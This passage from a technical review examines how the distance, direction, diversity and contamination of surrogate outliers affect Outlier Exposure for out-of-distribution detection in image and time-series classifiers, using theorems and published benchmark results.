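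The ratio is least reliable where both densities are low. Hardly any training examples lie there, so the ratio depends on the shape of the two distributions' tails. In the example, we know the formula for the tails, but for images a network has to extrapolate them from training examples elsewhere. Where both densities are zero, the ratio is undefined. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to choose surrogate outliers whose distribution covers every possible input.

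Uniform noise formally meets that requirement, since every image has some chance of occurring, but it is a poor choice because its density is the same everywhere. Dividing by it therefore leaves the detector ranking inputs by the ID density alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues use this to explain why models that estimate the density of images make weak detectors. In effect, these models have only learned to tell their training images from noise. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found in 2018 that a density model trained on CIFAR-10 usually ranked images of house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 15.8%.

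A classifier trained with OE has no separate output for $p(i|x)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that with ideal training its top class probability, which is also its detection score, is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}+p(i|x)\left[\max_y p(y|x,i)-\frac{1}{k}\right]$$

where $p(y|x,i)$ is the probability that an ideal classifier trained without outliers would give to class $y$. When $p(i|x)$ is near 0, the score is close to $1/k$, as OE intends. When $p(i|x)$ is near 1, the score is simply the confidence the classifier would have had without OE.

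Suppose a plain three-class classifier would give an outlier a top probability of 0.98, and $p(i|x)$ has the value in the last column of the table. OE lowers the top probability to 0.34 if $m=3$ and to 0.66 if $m=6$, but leaves it at 0.98 if $m=10$.

In the ideal case, surrogate outliers that are too far away don't make AUROC much worse than it would be without OE, but the effort of collecting them is wasted. With $m=10$, the formula gives $p(i|x)$ above 0.9999 for every input below 4, which includes almost all the ID data and 84% of the test outliers. Differences in $p(i|x)$ among these inputs are too small to matter, so the score ranks them almost exactly as the plain classifier would.

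### Outliers in the wrong direction

The detector trained with surrogate outliers at 3 gives an input at −3 an ID probability of over 99.999%, although −3 is just as unusual as 3. Surrogate outliers have only two sides of the ID data to cover in one dimension, and many more directions in higher dimensions.

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2024) proves two theorems about this wider setting. Its method generates outliers for detectors that must withstand adversarial perturbations, small changes an attacker makes to an input to reverse the decision. In the theorems, the ID data come from $N(0,\sigma^2I)$, the test outliers from $N(a,\sigma^2I)$ and the surrogate outliers from $N(a',\sigma^2I)$, which are three round clouds of equal spread centred at 0, $a$ and $a'$. ID data make up half of the examples in both training and testing.

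One theorem takes $\sigma=1$ and assumes that the surrogate outliers are at least as far from the ID data as the test outliers, so $\lVert a'\rVert\ge\lVert a\rVert$. The angle $\theta$ between $a$ and $a'$ stays fixed, and the attacker can move each input by a small distance $\epsilon$. After rearrangement, the error of the detector that best resists such attacks on its training distributions is

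$$\Big[1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\big)\Big]+\Big[1-\Phi\big(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta-\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand bracket is the false alarm rate and the right-hand one is the share of test outliers missed. The expression adds the two rates, so the average error is half of it. By the theorem, this sum grows as the surrogate outliers move farther from the training data. Setting $\lVert a\rVert=3$, $\theta=0$ and $\epsilon=0$ gives the one-dimensional example. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the detector misses 15.9% of the test outliers when the surrogate outliers are at a distance of 3, 69% at 6 and 99.4% at 10.

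The theorem doesn't show that nearer outliers are always better, because it leaves out surrogate outliers that lie closer than the test outliers. The one-dimensional detector with $m=1$ produced its false alarms in that case. The proof also requires $\epsilon\le\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta$, so the direction of the surrogate outliers must be less than 90° from that of the test outliers. The paper excludes only an angle of exactly 90°, but its inequality fails for larger angles too. The error grows with distance even without an attacker, when $\epsilon$ is zero.

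The theorem about direction assumes that $\sigma$ is close to 0, so each cloud is almost a point. The test outliers may lie in any direction, at a known distance $\alpha$ from the ID data, and the theorem measures the detector's error in the worst direction. If all the surrogate outliers form one cloud, the worst-case error is 50%, because the detector classifies the ID data correctly but accepts every test outlier on the opposite side as ID. If the centres of the surrogate clouds evenly cover the sphere of radius $\alpha$, the best boundary becomes a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$ around the ID data, and the worst-case error falls to 0.

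The proof uses infinitely many surrogate clouds, but four would be enough in a plane. A test cloud lies nearer to a surrogate cloud than to the ID data whenever the angle between the two clouds is under 60°, and with four surrogate clouds spaced 90° apart, every direction is within 45° of one of them. But the number needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

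This theorem also places the surrogate outliers at the same distance as the test outliers. If the surrogates were more than twice as far out as the test outliers, the boundary sphere would enclose every test outlier and the detector would miss them all. So, at least in this model, surrogates that cover every direction can still fail if they lie too far out.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves a related result without assuming Gaussian clouds. Adding more kinds of outlier to the surrogate set does not raise an upper bound on the detector's error. Any detector that does well on the wider set must also do well on the narrower one, so widening the set can only rule out candidate detectors. The bound may stay the same, though, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

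Real outlier collections are usually much more spread out than a single cloud, and this can help a great deal. In the one-dimensional example, if the surrogate outliers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, more than half of them lie over 6 units from the centre of the ID data, but a few lie close by on either side. The best detector then accepts only inputs between about −2.16 and 2.16. It misses 20% of the test outliers, raises false alarms on 3.1% of the ID data, and gives inputs at 3 and −3 the same ID probability of 10%. This spread may be why 80 Million Tiny Images worked so well as a source of outliers, since most of its pictures look nothing like any particular class but some do.

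### The gap between surrogate and test outliers

In the cases so far, surrogate outliers did harm when the test outliers lay nearer to the ID data or in a different direction. Both are examples of the surrogate–test gap, which Wang and colleagues consider the central weakness of OE. They argue that a deployed model inherits the bias of its surrogate outliers.

A companion paper from an overlapping group, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turns the argument into a bound. Under certain assumptions, with high probability,

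$$R_D(\hat w)\;\le\;\min_w\big[R_I(w)+\alpha R_A(w)\big]+\alpha L\,W(D_O,D_A)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

In this formula, $\hat w$ denotes the trained network's parameters, $R_I$ is the average loss on ID data, and $R_A$ is the average outlier loss on surrogate outliers. $R_D$ is the loss that matters in deployment, the ID loss plus $\alpha$ times the outlier loss on the outliers the model actually meets, where $\alpha$ is a weight like $\lambda$ in the OE objective. The numbers of ID examples and surrogate outliers are $n$ and $m$. $W(D_O,D_A)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and surrogate outliers, the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. $L$ limits how fast the outlier loss can change as an input moves.

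More training data of the same kind shrinks the last two terms but does not change the Wasserstein distance.

This is only an upper limit on the error, so a wide gap weakens the guarantee without proving that detection will fail. The limit is also symmetrical, while the error in the Gaussian example depends on which outliers are used for training. The Wasserstein distance between $N(3,1)$ and $N(10,1)$ is 7 in either direction. But a detector trained on surrogate outliers at 10 misses 97.7% of the test outliers at 3, while one trained on surrogate outliers at 3 catches practically all test outliers at 10. If real networks behaved the same way, training on nearby outliers would be enough to detect distant ones.

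### Do deep networks behave like the example?

Part of the argument applies to any network because it depends only on the loss. The loss has no term for inputs outside the two training sets, and its outlier term stops changing the network once predictions on the surrogate outliers are uniform.

However, a network's parameters affect its predictions everywhere, so training on distant outliers can improve predictions on inputs unlike those outliers. For instance, the web photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues used with their house-number classifier helped it detect emojis, cutting the rate of false alarms from 11.4% to 0.3%. This is consistent with the mechanism, because a network can extrapolate well even where training doesn't constrain its predictions.

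Unlike in the Gaussian example, where the positions of the surrogate outliers are fixed, a deep network learns its own features and can move the outliers away from the ID data during training. How far away they end up depends on whether some cue separates them easily, as capital letters do for Wikipedia text even where its content is close to the training text. A developer therefore can't reliably judge the relevant distance by eye.

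*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* contains a direct check on what happens beyond the surrogate outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 classifiers house numbers as surrogate outliers and tested them on seven other outlier sets. OE left the average share of outliers accepted as ID almost unchanged, at 63.7% compared with 64.6% without it, much as the formula for its score predicts. (With CIFAR-100 the average did improve, from 82.3% to 73.9%, but one kind of artificial noise accounts for the whole gain.)

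They also trained two detectors that estimate $p(i|x)$ directly, one with an extra class for outliers and one with an extra two-way output. Both rejected almost every house number. On the other seven sets, the detector with the extra class accepted 54.3% of the outliers and the one with the two-way output accepted 73.0%. In theory both learn the same quantity, and they agree perfectly where they have surrogate outliers, so the difference must come from how each network extrapolates. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also found house numbers less useful than near outliers, in its case for CIFAR-100 classifiers.

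*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* supports the claim that a cue for one kind of outlier may be useless for another. In one experiment, a network learned to classify keyboards, porcupines and an added outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. This is a severe test because the network had only two kinds of surrogate outlier, and an explicit outlier class instead of OE's uniform target.

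Another experiment in the paper used a network trained on ImageNet without any outliers. Keeping only the 32 feature directions that best suited one set of outliers made a distance-based detector better at finding those outliers but significantly worse at finding textures and the species photographs of iNaturalist.

The result of the Gaussian example that transfers least well is that training on near outliers also works for distant ones. This result depends on the log-odds continuing to fall linearly beyond the surrogate outliers. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) raised a similar possibility for deep networks. On a two-dimensional problem with two Gaussian classes, it compared outliers drawn from a square 100 units wide with outliers from a square 40 units wide. The smaller square has only 16% of the area, so the same number of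 outliers covers the neighbourhood of the ID data about six times as densely. The paper concluded that nearby outliers could be more effective, and suggested that their effect might spread outwards to the rest of the space.

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) tested this on a similar problem and found that the effect doesn't necessarily spread to more distant points. When the outliers lay only around the edge of the ID data, a ReLU classifier trained to give uniform predictions on them was highly confident on many points farther out. The problem was less severe in networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs. Drawing the outliers from the whole square solved it, and so did adding an outlier class, at least within that square.

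However, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) reports earlier theoretical work showing that networks with an added class can still become arbitrarily confident far from the data. This fits the proof by Hein and colleagues that one logit in a ReLU network usually outgrows the others along a line leading outward.

A milder sign of the same trade-off appears in real images. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight during OE training, the classifier detected the hardest anomalies better but noise slightly worse.

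## What do experiments that change only the outlier set show about distance?

An experimenter can test the effect of distance by changing only the surrogate outliers and keeping the detector, training data and test outliers the same. Mirzaei and colleagues did this with ALOE and ATD, two existing detectors trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. Both detectors normally take their surrogate outliers from Tiny ImageNet. When the researchers replaced it with SVHN, MNIST or Gaussian noise, both detectors performed notably worse, especially under attack.

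Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the drop to distance, because digits and noise look less like CIFAR-10 than Tiny ImageNet does. But the replacements also change diversity, realism and the surrogate–test gap, any of which could account for part of the drop. Diversity falls because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, while SVHN and MNIST have ten each and Gaussian noise is a single kind of image. Noise is also less realistic, since it isn't a picture of anything. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet both show everyday objects and animals, so every replacement widens the surrogate–test gap.

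The 2018 failure of noise-distorted outliers is also ambiguous, because Hendrycks and colleagues made these outliers by adding Gaussian noise to the ID images themselves. A noisy picture of a frog still shows a frog, so the outliers were as close as possible to the training data in content and differed only in texture.

The text preprocessing comes closer to isolating the effect of distance, because it made the Wikipedia outliers look more like the training text while barely changing their subjects or variety. Detection improved, which suggests that similarity in style can matter by itself.

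However, the web photographs that helped the house-number classifier detect emojis were far from both the training digits and the emojis. Web photographs also helped in a preliminary experiment with MNIST, raising average precision from 94.2% to 97.0%. Digits look so unlike most other images that a detector can apparently learn to distinguish them using almost any varied set of photographs.

### Seven outlier sources in one detector

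In a larger comparison, Mirzaei and colleagues trained the same detector with seven sources of outliers:

- Gaussian noise.
- ImageNet photographs.
- MixUp: ImageNet photographs blended with ID images.
- FITYMI: images from a generator that trained on the ID data but stopped early, so its pictures differ visibly from real ones.
- GOE: images that a pretrained generator makes for sparsely populated regions of the ID data.
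- Dream-OOD: images that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion makes from unlikely points in a space shared by pictures and text.
- RODEO, their own method: ID images that a generator has altered towards a related or damaged object.

The detector is a classifier with an extra class for outliers, and its output for that class is the detection score. In each run, one class of a dataset counts as normal and the other classes supply the test outliers. Training is adversarial, meaning an algorithm first alters each training image slightly to raise the loss.

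The table gives AUROC in per cent, first on unaltered test images and then under attack. The attack alters each image in 1,000 small steps to make outliers look normal and normal images look like outliers. It can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, or 2/255 in the larger images. An AUROC of 0% means that the detector rated every outlier as more normal than every normal image. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

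| Dataset | Gaussian noise | ImageNet | MixUp | FITYMI | GOE | Dream-OOD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 / 15.2 | 87.3 / 69.3 | 59.4 / 30.8 | 29.5 / 15.5 | 67.4 / 38.0 | 58.2 / 24.7 | 87.4 / 70.2 |
| MNIST | 60.1 / 11.6 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 59.6 / 1.7 | 76.0 / 51.1 | 80.3 / 58.3 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 99.4 / 94.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.7 / 15.0 | 93.0 / 82.0 | 74.2 / 47.8 | 52.2 / 30.6 | 63.7 / 47.1 | 66.8 / 45.9 | 95.6 / 87.2 |
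| MVTec-AD | 41.9 / 0.0 | 64.6 / 0.0 | 58.5 / 0.5 | 43.5 / 7.2 | 62.8 / 18.0 | 55.0 / 12.7 | 61.5 / 14.9 |
| Head scans | 59.0 / 0.5 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 54.4 / 20.6 | 63.7 / 6.9 | 71.5 / 1.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 87.3 / 68.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 40.7 / 0.0 | 62.7 / 23.4 | 69.2 / 50.2 | 42.7 / 12.4 | 39.6 / 13.7 | 44.1 / 0.1 | 79.6 / 58.3 |
| Mean | 54.8 / 7.1 | 76.6 / 36.5 | 62.6 / 25.3 | 51.3 / 20.6 | 64.2 / 29.4 | 62.4 / 22.7 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

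(The paper prints 56.3 as FITYMI's mean on unaltered images, but the six values average 51.3.)

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs did almost as well as the outliers generated by RODEO, scoring 87.3% against 87.4%. On head scans, however, RODEO scored 87.3% and ImageNet only 61.8%, barely better than Gaussian noise at 59.0%.

This contrast is better evidence about distance than the swap in ALOE and ATD. ImageNet is equally diverse and realistic in the head-scan and CIFAR-10 rows, but its photographs are much farther from head scans than from CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. Head scans are also a harder test, because normal and abnormal scans look alike. But the same detector reaches 87.3% with other outliers, so the task can't be hopeless.

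The clothing pictures are a partial exception. They are small and grey and look little like ImageNet, yet ImageNet outliers scored 93.0%, only 2.6 points below RODEO. On the factory objects of MVTec-AD, ImageNet outliers did slightly better than RODEO on unaltered images, but both did poorly, much as web pictures had for Liznerski and colleagues.

Attacks make the differences between outlier sets much larger. With ImageNet outliers, the MNIST detector's score fell from 90.0% to 42.8%, while with RODEO images it fell only from 99.4% to 94.6%. A cue that separates handwritten digits from colour photographs may work on unaltered test images but be easy for an attacker to disturb. Most users of OE don't train adversarially, and they train the model to give uniform predictions on outliers instead of adding an outlier class, so the results under attack probably overstate how much distance matters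 to them. The researchers also designed the best source in the table themselves.

### A combined score for closeness and diversity

Mirzaei and colleagues also tried to measure what makes an outlier set useful. Their score, called FDC, combines closeness and diversity in one number:

$$\text{FDC}=\log\!\left(1+\frac{\text{Density}\times\text{Coverage}}{\text{FID}}\times 10^4\right)$$

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far apart two sets of images are in the feature space of a pretrained network. Density and coverage both use a sphere around each ID image in the same feature space, just large enough to reach the image's $k$-th nearest ID neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one outlier. Density is the average number of spheres that an outlier falls into, divided by $k$.

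Suppose there are ten ID images and five outliers, $k$ is 2, and each outlier falls into exactly one sphere. The density is then 0.5. The coverage is 0.1 if all five fall into the same sphere and 0.5 if they fall into five different spheres.

FDC measures how well the outliers surround the ID data, not how many kinds of outlier there are, although a high FDC is meant to indicate outliers that are both close and diverse. Density and coverage only count outliers that lie near ID images, so a set that shows a thousand kinds of object has an FDC of zero if none of its images falls into a sphere. Halving the FID also has the same effect on FDC as doubling the coverage, so a developer can't tell from the score whether closeness or diversity made the difference.

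FDC doesn't predict detection reliably either. These are the results for CIFAR-10 on unaltered images:

| Surrogate outliers | FDC | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RODEO | 3.674 | 87.4 |
| MixUp | 3.342 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet | 3.205 | 87.3 |
| FITYMI | 0.683 | 29.5 |
| Dream-OOD | 0.619 | 58.2 |
| GOE | 0.589 | 67.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.024 | 64.4 |

RODEO has the highest FDC on all six datasets and the best AUROC on five of them, which supports FDC as a predictor of detection performance. But MixUp has a higher FDC than ImageNet and a much lower AUROC, and noise has the lowest FDC but a higher AUROC than three of the other sources. On MNIST, ImageNet has an FDC of 0.152 and an AUROC of 90.0%, while Dream-OOD has an FDC of 1.210 and an AUROC of 80.5%.

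A likely reason MixUp fails is that its blended images look like double exposures. The detector can learn to recognise the overlay, which is absent from the test outliers because they are ordinary photographs of other classes. The blend also keeps part of the normal object, so the detector learns to treat some features of normal images as signs of an outlier. FDC doesn't reflect either problem because it only measures where the images lie in another network's feature space.

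### Near outliers that show no real object

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses OE's loss to compare three sets of surrogate outliers: SVHN, CIFAR-10 and artificial near outliers. The ID data came from CIFAR-100, and images from Tiny ImageNet served as independent test outliers. The paper repeats the comparison with two network architectures.

To make the near outliers, they trained an image generator to imitate the look of CIFAR-100 while avoiding its classes. One term in the generator's loss penalised visual difference from the training images. Another rewarded disagreement among six classifiers, measured as

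$$\text{MI}(x)=\text{Ent}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(x)\Big]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Ent}\big[p_t(x)\big]$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the prediction of classifier $t$, $T$ is the number of classifiers and $\text{Ent}$ is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a fox and another is certain that it shows a wolf, their average prediction is half and half. With natural logarithms, this average has an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers give half to each animal, the disagreement is 0.

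The experimenters kept only images with a disagreement between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit removes images that look too much like a known class, and the upper limit removes those too different from the ID data. The table shows the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet as a percentage.

| Surrogate outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| SVHN | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
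| Artificial near outliers | 84.4 | 85.6 |

The ranking of the outlier sets matches their distance from the training data in both networks, although SVHN and CIFAR-10 give nearly the same results with the Wide ResNet. Outlier Exposure lowered classification accuracy by less than one point in every case.

SVHN and CIFAR-10 are an unusually good pair for this question because the surrogate–test gap changes while the number of classes and the realism stay the same. Both consist of real 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, but Tiny ImageNet looks more like CIFAR-10 than like SVHN's house numbers.

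The paper describes the artificial outliers made from ImageNet as patches of the original classes in an odd order, which makes them unrecognisable. If the CIFAR-100 ones are similar, outliers can be close enough to the training data to be useful without showing real objects. They still need to have something in common with the training images, which here was their colours and local texture.

Training on near outliers also improved detection of distant ones. Training the ResNet-50 on the artificial outliers raised its AUROC on house numbers from 81.0% to 87.0%. Training on house numbers helped less, raising the AUROC on the artificial outliers from 56.4% to 60.5% and on CIFAR-10 from 79.0% to 80.0%. This resembles the Gaussian example, in which training on near outliers enabled the detector to catch distant ones but not the reverse.

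### Training on far outliers and testing on near ones

That asymmetry did not hold consistently in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026), which tested both directions on recordings such as heartbeats, sounds and movements. The 158 datasets came from two archives, UCR for single-channel recordings and UEA for multichannel ones. Each dataset in turn supplied the ID data, and the others in its archive supplied the outliers. Outliers from the same kind of recording counted as near, and all others as far.

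The researchers trained with far outliers and tested on near ones, and vice versa. Unlike OE, their method makes two altered copies of each surrogate outlier, pulls the copies' representations together and pushes them away from those of ID examples and other outliers. At test time, the detector measures how far an input's representation lies from the known classes. In the table, FPR95 is the percentage of outliers that the detector accepts as ID. MixOE is an addition that creates more varied training examples by mixing existing ones.

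| Test outliers | Surrogate outliers | Archive | Without outliers | With outliers | With MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | UCR | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| Near | Far | UEA | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| Far | Near | UCR | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Far | Near | UEA | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

Training on far outliers made the detector slightly better at detecting near ones in both archives. Training on near outliers improved detection of far ones in UCR but worsened it in UEA, the opposite of what one would expect from the Gaussian example.

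The harm in UEA came from a small part of the data. FPR95 fell for each of the five largest kinds of recording but rose from 1.32% to 5.55% for the remaining kinds combined. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the near pool was smaller and less diverse than the far pool, and mixing the examples lowered the overall FPR95 to 3.03%. Lack of variety therefore explains the harm at least as well as closeness does.

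In this study, ordinary OE did worse than a standard classifier trained without outliers. With the maximum softmax probability as the score for both, OE accepted 72.6% of the near outliers in UCR and 76.1% in UEA, while the standard classifier accepted 67.0% and 62.5%. Whether far outliers helped or hurt therefore depended on the training loss and the detection score.

### The same outliers with different losses

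In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) kept the outlier set fixed and found an even larger effect of the loss. The classifier sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. Its surrogate outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, which covers subjects outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify these photographs with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

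| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| OE | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Explicit outlier class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Energy fine-tuning uses the score $E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Training lowers this score for ID images and raises it for surrogate outliers. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the score changes when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount.

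General photographs are far from close-up pictures of leaves, but using them as outliers still greatly improved detection, even on flowers. The size of the gain on flowers is uncertain because the paper's text gives the classifier without outliers an AUROC of 58%, not 41.5%.

Shah treats the explicit class as an approximate upper bound, because that detector was trained with labelled outliers from the start. But OE and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also as outliers. They differed in training, starting from the finished leaf classifier, while the detector with the explicit class started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. An extra class is not always better. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers with a reject class were weaker detectors than ordinary ones, even with OE.

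The test sets also show that a person's sense of distance can be unreliable. For most methods, cars and flowers were about equally difficult and textures were easiest, although Shah had expected cars to be easy and flowers to be hard because flowers look more like leaves. None of the three sets contains apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease, which would be much nearer to the training data and probably a harder test for outliers as general as these.

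### Why distance is hard to isolate

In most of these comparisons, the better surrogate outliers had the same format and texture as the ID data but different content, as with Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10, preprocessed Wikipedia text, altered head scans and the artificial near outliers for CIFAR-100. Far outliers were good enough when the test outliers were also very different from the training data, such as emojis for a house-number classifier or cars for a leaf classifier. Closeness alone did not make surrogate outliers effective, as the CIFAR-10 results with blended images and the half-trained generator's output showed.

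These results fit the earlier explanation that a network learns whichever cue most easily separates the surrogate outliers from the ID data. A double exposure is an easy cue, but ordinary test outliers lack it. The absence of a leaf is also an easy cue, and cars, textures and flowers all share it. Outliers nearer to the training data offer fewer easy cues, and a more diverse set makes any single cue less likely to work on all of them. This is an inference, because the experiments measured detection performance, not which cues the networks used.

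For the same reason, it is hard to attribute a particular gain to distance. Replacing photographs with digits or noise moves the outliers farther from the training data, but it also makes them less diverse and less like the test outliers. Realism varies as well, and the results on it are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that real photographs worked better than synthetic outliers, while the unrecognisable near outliers of 2022 worked better than the real photographs in CIFAR-10.

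A cleaner experiment would use four surrogate sets of equal size, containing near outliers of few kinds, near outliers of many kinds, far outliers of few kinds, and far outliers of many kinds. It would train a detector on each set and test it on near and far outliers it had not seen. Lunardi and colleagues come closest because they test in two directions, but to measure the effect of distance alone, they would have had to reduce the far pool to the size and variety of the near one.

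## Can surrogate outliers be too close to the training data?

Outliers that resembled the training data usually beat distant ones in these comparisons, but they can be too close. In the one-dimensional example, surrogate outliers only 1 unit from the ID mean led to false alarms on 31% of the ID data. The worst single outliers that Liznerski and colleagues found often shared colours with the normal class. In the extreme case, a surrogate outlier is another picture of a class in the training data.

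### When the outliers include known classes

Contamination gives the network conflicting targets for pictures of the same class, so it settles on a compromise. Let $c$ be the contamination rate, the share of surrogate outliers that are really ID examples. For an input that plainly belongs to class $y$, the best prediction minimises $-\log f_y(x)+\lambda c\,H(\mathcal{U};f(x))$, which gives

$$f_y(x)=\frac{1+\lambda c/k}{1+\lambda c}$$

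With ten classes and $\lambda=0.5$, this is 0.96 at 10% contamination, 0.82 at 50% and 0.71 at 95%. Real outliers should still get 0.1 per class, so in theory a detector could separate the two groups even when most of the outlier set is contaminated. In practice, the detector has less to learn from, since at 95% contamination only one surrogate outlier in twenty carries any information about real ones.

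Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the damage and proposed a loss that reduces it. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used half of the training images as ID data and mixed the other half into surrogate outliers from the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six test sets of house numbers, textures and scenes. Without surrogate outliers, the scores were 91.8% for CIFAR-10 and 79.5% for CIFAR-100.

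| Contamination | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, Taylor OE | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, Taylor OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 98.9 | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| 25% | 98.7 | 98.8 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| 50% | 98.3 | 98.7 | 85.0 | 91.2 |
| 90% | 95.6 | 98.1 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| 95% | 92.2 | 97.5 | 71.9 | 84.6 |

Ordinary OE lost only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 when half the outliers were contaminated. On CIFAR-100, it lost 5 points at the same contamination rate, and at 90% contamination it did worse than using no outliers.

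Fukuda and Aizawa noticed that a classifier is most confident on ID images, so contaminating images start with the highest outlier loss. Their remedy uses the series

$$-\log p=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

and keeps only the first $t$ terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Taylor}}(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-f_c(x'))^n}{n}$$

(The paper prints $n!$ instead of $n$, but that series doesn't equal $-\log p$. It would also make the choice of $t$ almost irrelevant beyond a few terms, contrary to the paper's own results.)

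The derivative of $-\log p$ is $-1/p$, and truncating the series after $t$ terms multiplies it by $1-(1-p)^t$. With $t=30$, this factor is almost 1 for a probability of 0.2, but 0.26 for a probability of 0.01 and 0.003 for 0.0001. The loss therefore gives almost no weight to classes that the classifier rates as very unlikely.

Suppose a cat photograph is included by mistake in the outliers for the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, and the classifier gives it probabilities of 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The derivative of the loss with respect to the cat logit is 0.67 under ordinary OE and 0.002 with $t=30$, so in the second case the photograph has almost no effect on training. For an outlier with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two losses give nearly the same derivative for the largest logit, 0.27 and 0.26.

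The trained networks behaved as intended. After fine-tuning with 90% contamination, the networks trained with ordinary OE made nearly uniform predictions on both the real outliers and the contaminating images, while those trained with Taylor OE did so mainly on the real outliers.

The best $t$ depends on the task. When Fukuda and Aizawa varied it for one test set, $t=20$ worked best on CIFAR-10 at 90% contamination and $t=30$ at 50%. On CIFAR-100, the best value was 300, the largest they tried. A larger $t$ works better there because a uniform prediction over 100 classes gives each one a probability of 0.01, where the factor leaves only 26% of the derivative with $t=30$ but 95% with $t=300$.

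Taylor OE also beat ordinary OE on CIFAR-100 when the outliers were nominally clean, perhaps because the web pictures include CIFAR-100 classes that nobody removed. But the loss depends only on the classifier's confidence, so it also ignores a real outlier that the classifier confidently labels a cat, which is the kind of error OE is meant to correct.

Fukuda and Aizawa use this weakness to explain why Taylor OE didn't consistently benefit from a method that generates harder outliers. That explanation is doubtful, because on CIFAR-100 the harder outliers raised FPR95 about as much with ordinary OE (54.6% to 56.9%) as with Taylor OE (45.5% to 47.6%). Other methods try to separate the ID examples from the outliers before training.

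### Accuracy on familiar inputs

An outlier that belongs to no known class can still cause a milder version of this conflict. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured it by comparing the ordinary test accuracy of classifiers trained with and without outliers. Without outliers, accuracy was 95.11% on CIFAR-10 and 76.01% on CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy with outliers, in per cent, where ICE is their own method.

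| Outlier loss | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 95.23 | 94.88 | 75.82 |
| Energy | 95.88 | 94.13 | 75.75 |
| ICE | 96.02 | 96.38 | 77.74 |

OE did little harm to accuracy, and fine-tuning raised it slightly. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that its effect on accuracy would be negligible, and in their experiments training from scratch improved accuracy.

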